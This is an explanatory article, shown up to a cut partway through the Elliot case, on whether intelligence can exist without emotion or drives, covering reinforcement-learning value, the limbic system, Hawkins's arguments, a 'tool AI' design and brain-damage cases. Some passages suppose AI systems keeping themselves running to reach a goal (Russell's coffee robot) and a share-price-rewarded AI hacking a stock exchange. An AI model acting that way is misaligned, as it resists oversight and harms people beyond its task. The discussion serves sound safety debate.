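# Intelligence without emotion, motivation or pain

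## What do emotion, motivation, pain and "limbic system" mean here?

Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about whether a mind could be intelligent without emotions, drives or pain, and the two sides often use the same words to mean different things. One side takes intelligence to be the ability to build an internal model of the world that predicts what will happen and what would follow from an action. On this view, emotions and drives are separate from intelligence, and an artificial mind could do without them. The engineer and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, for example, distinguishes an "old brain" that has drives from a "new brain" that thinks. The other side holds that thinking itself depends on something that marks outcomes, and even individual thoughts, as good or bad.

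### Emotion, feeling, motivation, drive and goal

Suppose Ana has eaten nothing since breakfast. In the evening she chooses a noodle restaurant ten minutes away and sets off. Halfway there, a large dog rushes at the garden gate beside her. She freezes, forgets about dinner and looks for a way across the road.

Ana's hunger is a *drive*, an inborn source of motivation that returns every day whatever she plans. Dinner at that restaurant is her *goal*, the outcome she chooses her actions to achieve. *Motivation* is whatever turned her knowledge of a possible dinner into the effort of getting off the sofa. Her fear of the dog is an *emotion*. It involved an evaluation of her situation and changed her attention, thinking and movements. Her conscious experiences of fear and hunger are *feelings*. *Affect* is the general word for states that are good or bad for the one who has them, including emotions,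 moods, urges and the unpleasantness of pain.

Not everyone defines these terms this way. The review *Towards a comparative science of emotion* cites a tally of 92 definitions of emotion and nine sceptical remarks about defining it at all. Still, most researchers who study humans accept some version of a five-part view, in which an emotion is a loosely coordinated change in feeling, cognition, readiness to act, outward expression and bodily physiology. Because the coordination is loose, some of these parts can change while another doesn't.

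Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, defines an emotion by what it does, not by how it feels. Emotions control behaviour at a level between reflexes, which are fast but rigid, and deliberate planning, which is flexible but slow. Ana's fear has the features on Adolphs's provisional list. It takes priority over dinner, and it has a valence, meaning that it represents the situation as bad and pushes her away from it. A car or a stranger could have caused the same state, and it could have led her to run or to shout. It can grow from unease to panic, and it outlasts the bark. Adolphs does not count hunger, thirst or pain as emotions, chiefly because they are not about something in the surroundings, so pain is affect but not an emotion.

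*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes an experiment in which thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their ratings of their own mood did not change. But after happy faces they poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and offered more money for it, than after neutral faces, and after angry faces they did the reverse. The effect appeared only in people who were already thirsty, and Berridge grants that a glimpsed smile does not produce a full emotion. The result supports the modest claim that a reaction can be positive or negative, and can steer behaviour, without showing up in what people report feeling.

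The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux once held a similar view, writing in *Emotion Circuits in the Brain* (2000) that emotional responses do not require conscious feelings. In *Rethinking the emotional brain* (2012), LeDoux preferred the term "survival circuits" for the machinery that humans share with other animals, and later reserved "emotion" for the conscious experience. Part of the disagreement between LeDoux and Berridge is about vocabulary, since both distinguish the reaction from the experience. The rest is about whether animals feel anything, which a definition cannot settle.

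Knowing about an emotion is also different from having one. Adolphs cites a patient known as S.M., who had lost the amygdala (a cluster of cells deep in the temporal lobe) on both sides. She could describe fear and its causes, but she showed no fear when she handled snakes.

The terms for motivation are just as imprecise. *The dark side of emotion* quotes the psychologist Dalbir Bindra, who called motivation a "rough label" for lasting states that make an animal start and keep up actions leading to particular outcomes. In a passage that appears in *On the Abilities of Unconscious Freudian Motivational Drives to Evoke Conscious Emotions*, Adolphs and Anderson regard the difference between drive and motivation as more conceptual than biological. The distinction is still useful because motivation can have sources other than a built-in drive. For example, Ana might have walked to the restaurant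 to keep a promise, even if she wasn't hungry.

A drive need not be unpleasant, either. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists thought of drives as unpleasant states that an animal acts to get rid of. Berridge recounts a test of that idea using hunger neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, which make mice eat when switched on. In one experiment, the mice later avoided a flavour that had accompanied the stimulation, as if the stimulation had been unpleasant. In another, mice worked to switch the same kind of neurons on, so an animal can evidently have the urge to eat without finding it unpleasant.

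*Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) sets out a behavioural test for goals. Behaviour counts as goal-directed only if it changes when the outcome loses its value or when the action stops producing the outcome. If Ana turns round when she hears that the restaurant has closed, she was pursuing a goal, but if she keeps walking because she always turns left at that corner, she was acting out of habit.

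### Three readings of "a mind without emotion"

"Intelligence without emotion, motivation or pain" can mean that the system feels nothing. It can also mean that nothing in the system performs the functions of emotion, with or without feeling. Or it can mean that the system has no goals of its own, that is, none that remain when nobody has given it a task. For example, a navigation app chooses turns to reach a destination that the driver has set.

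Any of these can be true while the other two are false, as some imaginary cases show.

- **It feels nothing.** A delivery robot has no conscious experience whatever. It protects its battery day and night, whoever has hired it, and a looming lorry puts it into a lasting state of alarm that halts its other tasks and makes it quicker to brake. It has a goal of its own, and the alarm does the work of fear.
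- **Nothing does emotion's work.** A planning system tries year after year, unasked, to cover an island with trees. It calculates every move in the same even way, and nothing ever seizes its attention or tilts its judgement. It also has a faint glow of contentment that affects nothing. Philosophers dispute whether a feeling without effects could exist, but the description does not contradict itself.
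- **It has no goals of its own.** A mind that can only watch sits through an endless film. Fear grips its attention and colours what it expects next, and it feels the fear. It never selects an action to bring anything about.

Showing that a machine feels nothing would therefore not settle whether it pursues goals. None of the three readings is about *capability*, which is what a system can do when given a task.

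### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by trial and error, has its own vocabulary for good and bad outcomes. A *reward* is a number that scores how well the system has done at one step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the standard formula:

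$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $t$ is the present step and $\gamma$ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by another $\gamma$. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

The future is usually uncertain, so a system needs the average return it can expect. That is the *value function*, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines for a situation $s$ and a policy $\pi$, the rule by which the system picks its actions:

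$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

Suppose it is raining and Ana's outing has three steps. Each half of the walk scores −1 and the meal scores +10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of being on the sofa with the policy "go to dinner" is

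$$V(\text{sofa}) = -1 + 0.9 \times (-1) + 0.81 \times 10 = 6.2$$

At the halfway point the value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and at the restaurant door it is 10. The value rises as the meal gets nearer, even though both halves of the walk are equally wet. Nothing in this version is random, so the value equals the return. *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) also uses this simplification for teaching. If the restaurant were closed half of all evenings, and a locked door scored 0, the last reward would average 5 and the value at the sofa would be only 2.15.

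The discount factor can reverse the decision. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the same walk is worth −1 − 0.3 + 0.9 = −0.4. If staying at home scores 0, an Ana who discounts that steeply stays home hungry, even though she knows as much about the restaurant as the Ana who goes.

Reward in this sense is not pleasure, since anyone can work out these sums on paper without enjoying them. A value function does part of what emotion does, because it marks situations as better or worse, but by itself it does not interrupt a walk or make anyone freeze.

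### How the limbic system became the emotional brain

The idea that emotion is a detachable part owes much to anatomy. In 1664 the physician Thomas Willis used the Latin word *limbus*, "border", for the rim of cortex that curves around the brainstem. Paul Broca described a "great limbic lobe" in 1878 and thought it dealt mainly with smell. In 1937 James Papez proposed a circuit for emotion. *Hippocampal–diencephalic–cingulate networks for memory and emotion* (Bubb, Kinnavane and Aggleton, 2017) describes its route from the hippocampus, a curled structure in the temporal lobe, through the hypothalamus and thalamus to the cingulate cortex on the brain's inner surface, and back to the hippocampus. Paul MacLean later added other structures, including the amygdala, and in 1952 introduced the name "limbic system".

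MacLean's reasoning relied on evolution. Anatomists of the time believed that only mammals had a neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Mammals are also especially good at reasoning and problem solving, so the neocortex seemed to produce thought, and the older tissue beneath it emotion. According to LeDoux, the theory was so convincing that many brain researchers considered emotion solved and moved on to cognition.

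The limbic system theory was challenged within a few years. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner reported that damage to the hippocampus, the central part of the system, caused a severe loss of long-term memory. MacLean had considered the hippocampus too primitive for memory. Later research confirmed its role, and *Papez's Forgotten Tract*, which sums up eighty years of that research, concludes that the Papez circuit matters more for memory than for emotion. The hippocampus had been included in the limbic system partly on a guess about its function, which proved wrong, but it stayed because the anatomical reasons still held. Damage to "the limbic system" can therefore destroy memory, whatever it does to emotion, so it doesn't reliably show what a mind loses when it loses emotion alone.

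There is also no agreed rule for which structures belong to the limbic system. A typical list, such as the one in *Imaging the Limbic System in Parkinson's Disease*, has the cingulate gyrus, hippocampus, parahippocampal gyrus, amygdala, mammillary bodies, hypothalamus and nucleus accumbens, but other researchers have added parts of the midbrain and even of the neocortex. A criterion based on emotional function would exclude the hippocampus. Evolutionary age doesn't work as a criterion because anatomists found in the late 1960s that other vertebrates have a rudimentary equivalent of the neocortex. Wiring doesn't set a clear boundary either, since Bubb and colleagues note that every structure in the Papez network has many connections outside it.

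LeDoux's sharpest complaint is that the theory had become impossible to refute. When a limbic area became active during an emotional task, researchers explained the activity by saying limbic areas handle emotion. When the same area became active during a cognitive task, they assumed the task had an emotional undertone.

### The reptile under the neocortex

MacLean later proposed a broader theory, the "triune brain". It described the brain as a stack of three layers, a reptilian one (the brainstem and the basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in movement), an early-mammal one (the limbic system) and a recent-mammal one (the neocortex), each with "its own special intelligence, its own subjectivity". Psychology textbooks still teach versions of it. Joseph Cesario and colleagues, in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), point out that neurobiologists discredited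 the theory long ago and that researchers who study the evolution of nervous systems unanimously reject it.

The layers did not evolve in that order. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* notes that the earliest jawed fish already had basal ganglia, well before there were reptiles. Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022), in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, explain that all vertebrates share the same basic brain regions but in different proportions. They compare this to an elephant's trunk, which is a snout of unusual proportions rather than a new organ added to one. The supposedly old parts also kept changing. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* describes clusters of cells in the human brainstem that other species lack.

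Steffen and colleagues go further and deny that the brain has any purely emotional or purely cognitive circuits. LeDoux rejected the limbic theory just as firmly, but thought two of MacLean's ideas were worth keeping: that emotions use relatively primitive circuits common to mammals, and that cognition can use other circuits somewhat independently, at least in some circumstances. The evidence against the triune brain refutes the claims that evolution added a thinking brain on top of an emotional one and that these layers work alone, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between LeDoux and Steffen and colleagues. Whether an engineer could build thinking without evaluation depends on what each process requires from the other, not on when the brain tissue evolved.

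Drives depend heavily on structures below the cortex, several of which many lists of the limbic system leave out. The hunger neurons in those mouse experiments are in the hypothalamus, which most lists include. The periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain, helps regulate breathing and heart rate and takes part in responses to pain. Adolphs describes it as the bottleneck through which threat signals lead to freezing or flight. Another midbrain region, the ventral tegmental area, sends signals to the nucleus accumbens along the brain's classic reward pathway, which Adolphs prefers to call a motivational system rather than an emotional one. Appetite can survive the loss of most of the limbic system. A patient known as Roger, whose illness destroyed much of it on both sides of his brain, would eat until he was sick unless someone stopped him.

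## What is the argument that intelligence needs no emotions or drives?

If drives depend on structures below the neocortex, an engineer might copy the neocortex and leave the drives out. Jeff Hawkins proposed this in *On Intelligence* (2004) and developed it in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He studies the neocortex to build machines that work on the same principles, and argues that such machines would have no ambitions unless someone deliberately gave them some.

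### Hawkins's map argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world.
2. In people and other mammals, the neocortex does this learning.
3. A model is like a map. It shows how to get somewhere and what would happen on the way, but it doesn't favour any destination.
4. Human emotions and basic drives come from the "old brain", which is Hawkins's term for everything outside the neocortex.
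5. So a machine with only an artificial neocortex would have no ambitions, and would get them only if its designers added them.

Hawkins compares the neocortex's model to a map, which a general could use to surround an army and a trader could use to exchange goods. The wish to fight or trade comes from the person holding the map. Similarly, an aggressive old brain would use the model to attack more effectively, and a benevolent one would use it to help.

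The argument is about what emotions do and where goals come from, not whether a machine would have experiences. In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins expects machines that work on the brain's principles to be conscious. He thinks they still wouldn't mind being switched off or scrapped, because fear of death comes from the old brain.

Hawkins also has an engineering reason for thinking that human-like emotions won't appear by accident. The human neocortex consists of about 150,000 cortical columns, small units with similar circuitry, so an engineer who could build one could build many. The old brain has many organs, including the amygdala and hypothalamus, each with its own design. Recreating human jealousy would therefore be much harder than creating intelligence. This is a good reason not to expect jealousy to appear by accident, but it doesn't rule out something simpler with similar effects.

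The argument relies heavily on its first premise, which is a definition of intelligence. Under that definition, a machine that understood everything and never did anything would count as fully intelligent. Anyone who thinks intelligence includes deciding what to do, or what to think about next, will reject the argument at that point. The fourth premise requires only that drives and modelling can be separated, not that the triune brain's account of evolution is correct.

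The map analogy is weakest for the most distinctive part of Hawkins's theory, his claim that the neocortex learns through movement. A person learns the layout of a house by walking through it and opening doors, so something has to choose which door to open next. A printed map requires no such choice because it is already finished, whereas the neocortex has to keep learning.

Hawkins accepts that a useful machine needs more than a map. In *A Thousand Brains*, he proposes combining a neocortex with a body and some equivalents of old-brain functions. The body can be virtual, such as a program that moves around the internet. The old-brain equivalents include basic movements, safety behaviours and goals. Without goals, Hawkins points out, construction robots sent to Mars might lie in the sun all day charging their batteries. He thinks intelligent machines will have goals, but that these will come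 from their designers and not from their intelligence.

Hawkins's research programme has since built goal-setting into the artificial neocortex itself. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), a white paper that Hawkins co-wrote, describes software modules, modelled on cortical columns, that propose "goal-states" (conditions to bring about) and split them into simpler ones. *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, a discussion on the project's forum, uses the example of making coffee. Separate modules model the day's plans, the kitchen layout, the coffee machine and its power button, and each acts when the task requires it. Every module has its own goal-state generator, which may correspond to one layer of a cortical column, though the forum post calls that speculative.

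This is compatible with Hawkins's main claim, because something outside the modules could still supply the original wish for coffee. But it means an artificial neocortex can set lesser goals that no designer listed, such as finding the power button.

### The argument from evolution

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun use evolution to reach a similar conclusion. Animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured those that had them. Intelligence also helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance, so people tend to assume that intelligence comes with a wish to dominate. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to have an instinct to survive or dominate.

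Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans are largely solitary, and only the males compete for dominance. They infer that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. These are brief observations about a few species, but one intelligent animal with no drive to dominate is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee one.

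Hawkins also argues that the greed and desire for dominance behind the European conquest of other continents were old-brain drives, and that most of the indigenous people who died were killed by introduced diseases, which have no intelligence. In *A Thousand Brains* he concludes that self-replication is much more dangerous than intelligence, and that a machine that neither replicates nor evolves won't suddenly want to enslave anyone.

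This shows that evolution is one source of such drives, but not that it is the only one. Zador and LeCun also define intelligence differently from Hawkins, as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. An intelligent system, by their definition, already has a goal, which left their argument open to criticism. In an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that even a robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have a reason to keep itself running.

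### A design for a machine without emotions

The most detailed version of Hawkins's argument appears in a 2023 paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*. The paper proposes "tool AIs", artificial experts that would each answer questions in one field, such as medicine or law. A tool AI would have an artificial neocortex but no counterpart to the amygdala or hypothalamus. The argument that it would form no goals of its own depends on two premises, that emotions originate outside the neocortex and that the neocortex needs emotions to form goals.

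The paper uses "emotion" in the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's sense, to mean a demand on the brain to do work that satisfies bodily needs. Panksepp identified seven basic emotions: seeking, lust, rage, fear, panic, care and play. His definition includes much of what other researchers call drives. This makes the second premise easier to accept, since it is a weaker claim that goals require some kind of urge than that they require fear or joy.

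There is good evidence for part of the first premise. Electrical stimulation deep in the brain reliably produces the basic emotions, and mammals with very different neocortices seem to share them. Circuits below the neocortex can therefore generate fear or rage. It is less clear that the neocortex never starts an emotion, because someone who panics on reading a letter from the bank has to understand the letter first. The paper's answer is that people build complex emotions such as shame out of the basic ones, so complex emotions also originate below the neocortex. That may be right, but the neocortex could still help start emotions that it can't produce alone.

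The second premise has less support, and the paper itself describes the neuroscientific evidence for it as indirect. One argument is that animals wouldn't work to stay alive without emotions, which suggests that emotions also create the goals involved. Another comes from Antonio Damasio's patients, whose brain damage had greatly reduced their emotions. They kept most of their intellectual abilities but made disastrous decisions, or couldn't decide at all. If the loss of emotion explains their difficulty, the finding supports the premise, but it also suggests that a competent adviser without emotions may be hard to build.

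The paper then describes three virtual reality scenarios. A spectator is gripped by a climber without ropes, and a gamer is absorbed in a fight for survival. Both want to continue until they visit a virtual meditation room, where they calm down and lose the desire. In the third, someone on a virtual roller coaster starts to feel sick and pulls off the goggles. The paper calls these experiments but reports no participants or measurements, so they are better read as thought experiments. Even if real people reacted this way, the results would show that emotions can create and remove goals, but not that only emotions can.

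The paper acknowledges that gap and tries to close it by considering a neocortex with no access to emotion. It argues that such a neocortex would have no goals because its models of the world are like maps. But the two premises were supposed to support that conclusion. The detailed version ends up relying on Hawkins's analogy for the claim that goals *require* emotion.

The design is more informative than the proof, because it shows what an engineer has to put back after taking emotions out:

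- **A substitute for curiosity.** A novelty detector draws the tool towards unfamiliar things. One existing version keeps statistical counts of a robot's experiences.
- **A check on progress.** The tool measures how much its predictions are improving, so that it doesn't get stuck on something it can't learn.
- **Two permanent goals.** The tool aims to learn about the world and to answer users' questions. Both goals sit inside the tool but outside its artificial neocortex.
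- **A rule for giving up.** The simplest option is a time limit on each question.
- **Other people's preferences.** When the tool is unsure what its users want, it asks them.

Suppose a doctor uses a medical tool to help choose between two treatments. One would probably give the patient two more years with constant nausea, and the other a year in comfort. The tool can predict both outcomes, but nothing in its model of the world makes either of them better, so it returns the choice to the doctor. The doctor talks to the patient, whose feelings about nausea and time determine the choice, so the decision still depends on emotion even though the tool has none.

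Although the design removes fear and anger, the tool still has goals and motivation of its own. Its artificial curiosity is a drive in the ordinary sense, and it would keep learning about the world even when nobody had asked it anything.

Asking for help also works better for large choices than for small ones. To answer one question, the tool might have to decide thousands of times which possibility to examine next and which to drop, and it can't ask the doctor each time. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that hard thinking needs rewards for this reason.

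The paper denies that steps like these would become goals. It describes thinking as movement through a mental map, where the places visited on the way are partial results that disappear when the tool has its answer. The tool would therefore never acquire a lasting goal of staying switched on. The goal-states in the Thousand Brains Project's software fit poorly with this account, although a goal-state need not outlast its task. The paper also accepts that a tool might pick up unintended goals from its human teachers, so a machine could acquire a goal that no designer decided to add. It accepts that testing might miss some of these goals, and it relies on human experts to check the tool's answers.

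### What goes in the Judge?

Byrnes agrees with much of Hawkins's picture of the brain but thinks it leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved. Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch during an animal's life and parts that evolution has mostly fixed in advance, rather than into an old brain and a new one. An essay in Asterisk magazine describes both parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, produces little of use at birth but gradually builds a model of the world and uses it to propose plans. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

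This division doesn't depend on which part evolved first, so it avoids the main objection to the triune brain. It also puts some structures in unexpected places, such as the amygdala, which Byrnes assigns to the learning side but Hawkins treats as part of the old brain.

In a dialogue in *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins imagines the old brain announcing that it is hungry. The neocortex calmly reports two places where there used to be food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The mention of tigers alarms the old brain, which releases chemicals that push the neocortex to drop the idea. Byrnes turns the dialogue into a two-box diagram in which the neocortex proposes ideas and a "Judge" marks them as good or bad. Byrnes and Hawkins agree that the neocortex is a general-purpose learner and that motivation is separate from it.

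Hawkins and Byrnes disagree about how hard it would be to build the Judge. Hawkins expects designers to install goals and safety features much as carmakers install automatic brakes. Byrnes asks what the code would be. For the robots whose job is to build a base on Mars, a simple Judge couldn't tell which plans would lead to a base. If the Judge were intelligent enough to understand what a base is, it would need motivation of its own, and the designers would face the same problem again.

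For example, the base needs an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that the robots don't have. The Judge has to favour ideas for finding lubricant, even though it has no concept of lubricant. Byrnes thinks it could do this by working backwards from the base, which is already marked as good. When the neocortex forms a plan in which an oxygen machine leads to a base, the Judge stores the pattern of activity for "oxygen machine" as good too. Repeating this process eventually marks the lubricant as good. This resembles the value function that made it worthwhile for Ana to leave the sofa.

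Byrnes sees two ways for this to go wrong. First, the rule in the Judge may not capture what the designers wanted. A machine that runs a company and is rewarded only for a higher share price might make good business decisions for a year or two and then hack the stock exchange. Second, the memorised scores may drift from the verdicts the Judge would give on the real outcomes. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, who has an old brain full of motivations and writes approvingly about how the neocortex can thwart it.

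The Judge doesn't have to be a simple rule. When a reader suggested a neural network trained to recognise patterns, Byrnes was open to the idea but didn't know what examples the network should learn from. Byrnes presents the whole question as an open problem that may or may not have a solution.

Human brains can attach old instincts to new ideas. The essay in Asterisk gives the example of a researcher who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist and feels ashamed. The steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist, so it can't have a built-in rule for this situation. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict how the steering subsystem will react. If an assessor learns which thoughts tend to come before shame, a new kind of embarrassment can trigger the old reaction.

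Several findings fit this theory. According to Asterisk, a 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put many specialised instructions there. Dopamine neurons in young songbirds respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older tutor, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which suggests that even a small brain uses many teaching signals. These findings don't show that Thought Assessors exist, and Byrnes has not fully worked out their biology or algorithms.

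The variety of cell types also fits Hawkins's remark that the old brain is made up of many separate organs. Hawkins sees that complexity as a reason to leave human emotions out of a machine. Byrnes thinks it suggests that human social instincts may be hard to write as code, which is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to have them.

### A component and a working system

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, Hawkins compared an artificial neocortex to a computer. A computer won't add a register (a small storage unit inside its processor) to itself, whatever software it runs. Hawkins is similarly confident about the neocortex, because an engineer who understands a mechanism knows what it can't do. But he also said that people who build a computer can't predict what others will use it for, which might include creating viruses. An engineer can understand a component without knowing everything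 that a system containing it will do.

The map argument gives good reason to think that a component which only models the world need not prefer one future to another, however accurate its model is. We can conclude much less from it about a machine that acts. Hawkins conceded in the same interview that one could argue a neocortex wouldn't be useful without some motivation, and both the tool design and Byrnes's diagram add a part that supplies motivation. That part needn't feel anything or resemble human fear. The map argument doesn't establish how simple the part could be, or whether designers could give it only the goals they intended.

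## What can people still do after losing brain areas tied to emotion?

Infections, tumours and inherited diseases sometimes destroy brain areas involved in emotion and leave most of the rest of the brain intact. Researchers have followed a few such patients for decades, and three come up often in arguments about intelligence and emotion. Roger lost most of his limbic system, S.M. lost her amygdala, and Elliot lost part of his frontal lobes. All three scored normally or better on intelligence tests but had serious trouble looking after themselves, for different reasons.

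### Roger

In 1980 Roger was a 28-year-old assistant manager in a department store. He went to hospital with a high fever and an intense headache, but a doctor diagnosed flu and sent him home. Later that week his colleagues found him unconscious in his apartment. He had herpes simplex encephalitis, a rare viral infection of the brain that mainly attacks limbic tissue and often stops sharply where that tissue ends.

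The virus destroyed all or much of the following areas on both sides of his brain:

- the amygdala, of which nothing remains
- the hippocampus, apart from perhaps a fifth of the left one, and much of the parahippocampal gyrus next to it
- the insula, a hidden fold of cortex that receives signals from inside the body
- the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes
- the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eye sockets
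- the temporal poles and the basal forebrain

On the right side the damage goes well beyond the limbic system and takes in the whole temporal lobe.

Scans of Roger's brain show no dead tissue in the hypothalamus, and his nucleus accumbens is smaller than normal but largely there. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012) add in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate* that the damage largely spares the brainstem, thalamus and basal ganglia. These structures produce hunger, freezing and attraction to rewards, so Roger kept most of the brain structures behind his drives despite losing much of the cortex involved in emotion.

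His intelligence barely changed. He scored 115 on a full IQ test in 1981, 107 on a revised version in 1994 and 106 on the next version in 1999. People generally score about eight points lower on the revised test, which explains the drop between his first two scores. On matrix reasoning, which involves finding the rule behind a pattern of shapes, he did better than 86% of people his age. He scored 108 for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, and he reached the 99th percentile at copying designs with coloured blocks.

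He did fail the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. He needed 120 moves over four attempts and didn't improve from one to the next. His amnesia is a more likely cause than poor planning, because he performed normally on the Tower of London, a similar puzzle that relies much less on remembering earlier attempts.

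Roger has severe amnesia. He scored 57 for general memory, 49 points below his IQ. He once learned nine words of a fifteen-word list and could recall only one of them half an hour later. He is bewildered each time he sees photographs of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and guesses that Russia is attacking America. He doesn't know how many years have passed since his illness.

Roger still has emotions. He laughs, tells jokes from a notebook he carries in his pocket, and walks up to strangers to chat. His parents and sister say that he is always happy, and happier than he was before the infection. He gets angry when someone limits his independence, such as by refusing him an apple when his blood sugar is high, but the anger passes within minutes. He still finds pain unpleasant. But he lacks most negative emotion. His score for negative feelings was the lowest possible, his score for positive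 ones was normal, and questionnaires found no sign of depression or anxiety. Many of those questions ask about the past two weeks, which Roger can't remember, so his family's observations are better evidence than his answers.

He has also kept his sense of self. Philippi and colleagues secretly rubbed black eye shadow on his nose, waited fifteen minutes for him to forget the contact, then sat him in front of a mirror. They concluded from this and other tests that he recognises himself, can tell his own actions from other people's and has a stable idea of who he is.

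He can't live alone, though. His parents looked after him until 2003, when he moved into a care home for people with brain injuries. His amnesia alone would prevent him from living independently, because he can't keep track of a job, a bill or a pan on the stove. He also overeats, because he never feels full and doesn't remember what he has already eaten. He rarely worries about anything, including his own condition. But he has kept some useful habits. Roger developed diabetes as a teenager, and he still checks his blood sugar, injects insulin three times a day and avoids sugary drinks.

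So Roger shows that a person can pass intelligence tests without an amygdala, an insula or most of the rest of the limbic cortex. But he isn't an example of intelligence without emotion, let alone without drives. He may not even be typical of people with such damage. *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, by Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues, describes a woman known as P.G., whose frontal and temporal lobes were damaged by the same infection Roger had. She was inattentive, sometimes impulsive and sometimes apathetic, and the only things she did unprompted were eating and playing games.

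### S.M., who is not afraid of snakes

S.M. has a rare genetic disease that destroyed her amygdala on both sides, probably during childhood, but left most of the rest of her brain intact. Her IQ, memory, language and perception are in the normal range. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her in a study published as *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011).

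She had told researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. In a pet shop she held a snake for more than three minutes, asked fifteen times whether she could touch one of the larger and more dangerous ones, and had to be stopped from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. When the researchers asked why she wanted to touch something she knew to be dangerous, she said she was overcome with curiosity. They then took her to a haunted house with five women she didn't know. She led the way, rated her fear at 0 throughout, and scared one of the actors playing monsters by poking them in the head.

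S.M. still feels other emotions. Funny films made her laugh, and disgusting ones made her shout in revulsion. For three months she carried a small computer that prompted her at random moments to rate how strongly she felt each of 50 emotions. She gave only six of them the lowest possible rating every time: afraid, nervous, scared, fearful, guilty and ashamed. Her highest average rating was for "fearless".

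She also understands fear. After the scary films, she said they would probably frighten most people. But knowing about a danger doesn't lead her to move away from it. On Ana's walk to the noodle restaurant, she might well have tried to stroke the dog.

People have held S.M. up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and a violent attack at home nearly killed her. She lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, which partly explains these events, but Feinstein and colleagues think that her difficulty in noticing threats and learning to avoid them has contributed. Her brain damage may also have a benefit. She was upset and angry after these events but not afraid, and two psychologists who interviewed her without knowing about her condition described her as resilient, even heroic.

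Feinstein (2013), in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, reported that S.M. could feel fear, although for a while it had seemed otherwise. S.M. and two other people without a working amygdala breathed air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked, compared with only three of the twelve healthy volunteers.

The earlier paper had more or less predicted this. S.M.'s cortex can still recognise a snake, and her brainstem and hypothalamus can still produce a fear reaction, but without an amygdala, recognising the snake can't trigger that reaction. A rise in carbon dioxide happens inside the body and can reach the brainstem by another route. S.M. can still feel fear, but threats in the outside world no longer trigger it, which is a much narrower loss than the phrase "the woman with no fear" suggests.

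### Elliot, and the socks

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the third patient in 1985 under the initials E.V.R. Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994) made him famous as Elliot. Elliot was a successful businessman, husband and father until he developed a brain tumour the size of a small orange. At 35 he had surgery to remove it and the frontal tissue it had ruined. He lost much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, on both sides. On the right, he also lost the white matter in the core of the frontal lobe.

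Afterwards he couldn't keep a job. He started ill-judged businesses, one with a disreputable partner his friends had warned him about, and lost all his savings. His marriage ended, and a second ended soon after. Yet his IQ was in the superior range, which is partly why the authorities refused him disability benefits.

Damasio expected specialised tests to expose a hidden intellectual problem in Elliot, but they didn't. In one test, the examiner repeatedly changes the rule for sorting cards without saying so. People with frontal damage tend to stick to the old rule, but Elliot had no trouble. He also made sensible estimates of how many giraffes there are in New York City. Asked how he could calm a spouse after breaking their flowerpot, he thought of as many ways as other people did. He was better than average at foreseeing the consequences of his actions, and his moral reasoning was normal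 or better.

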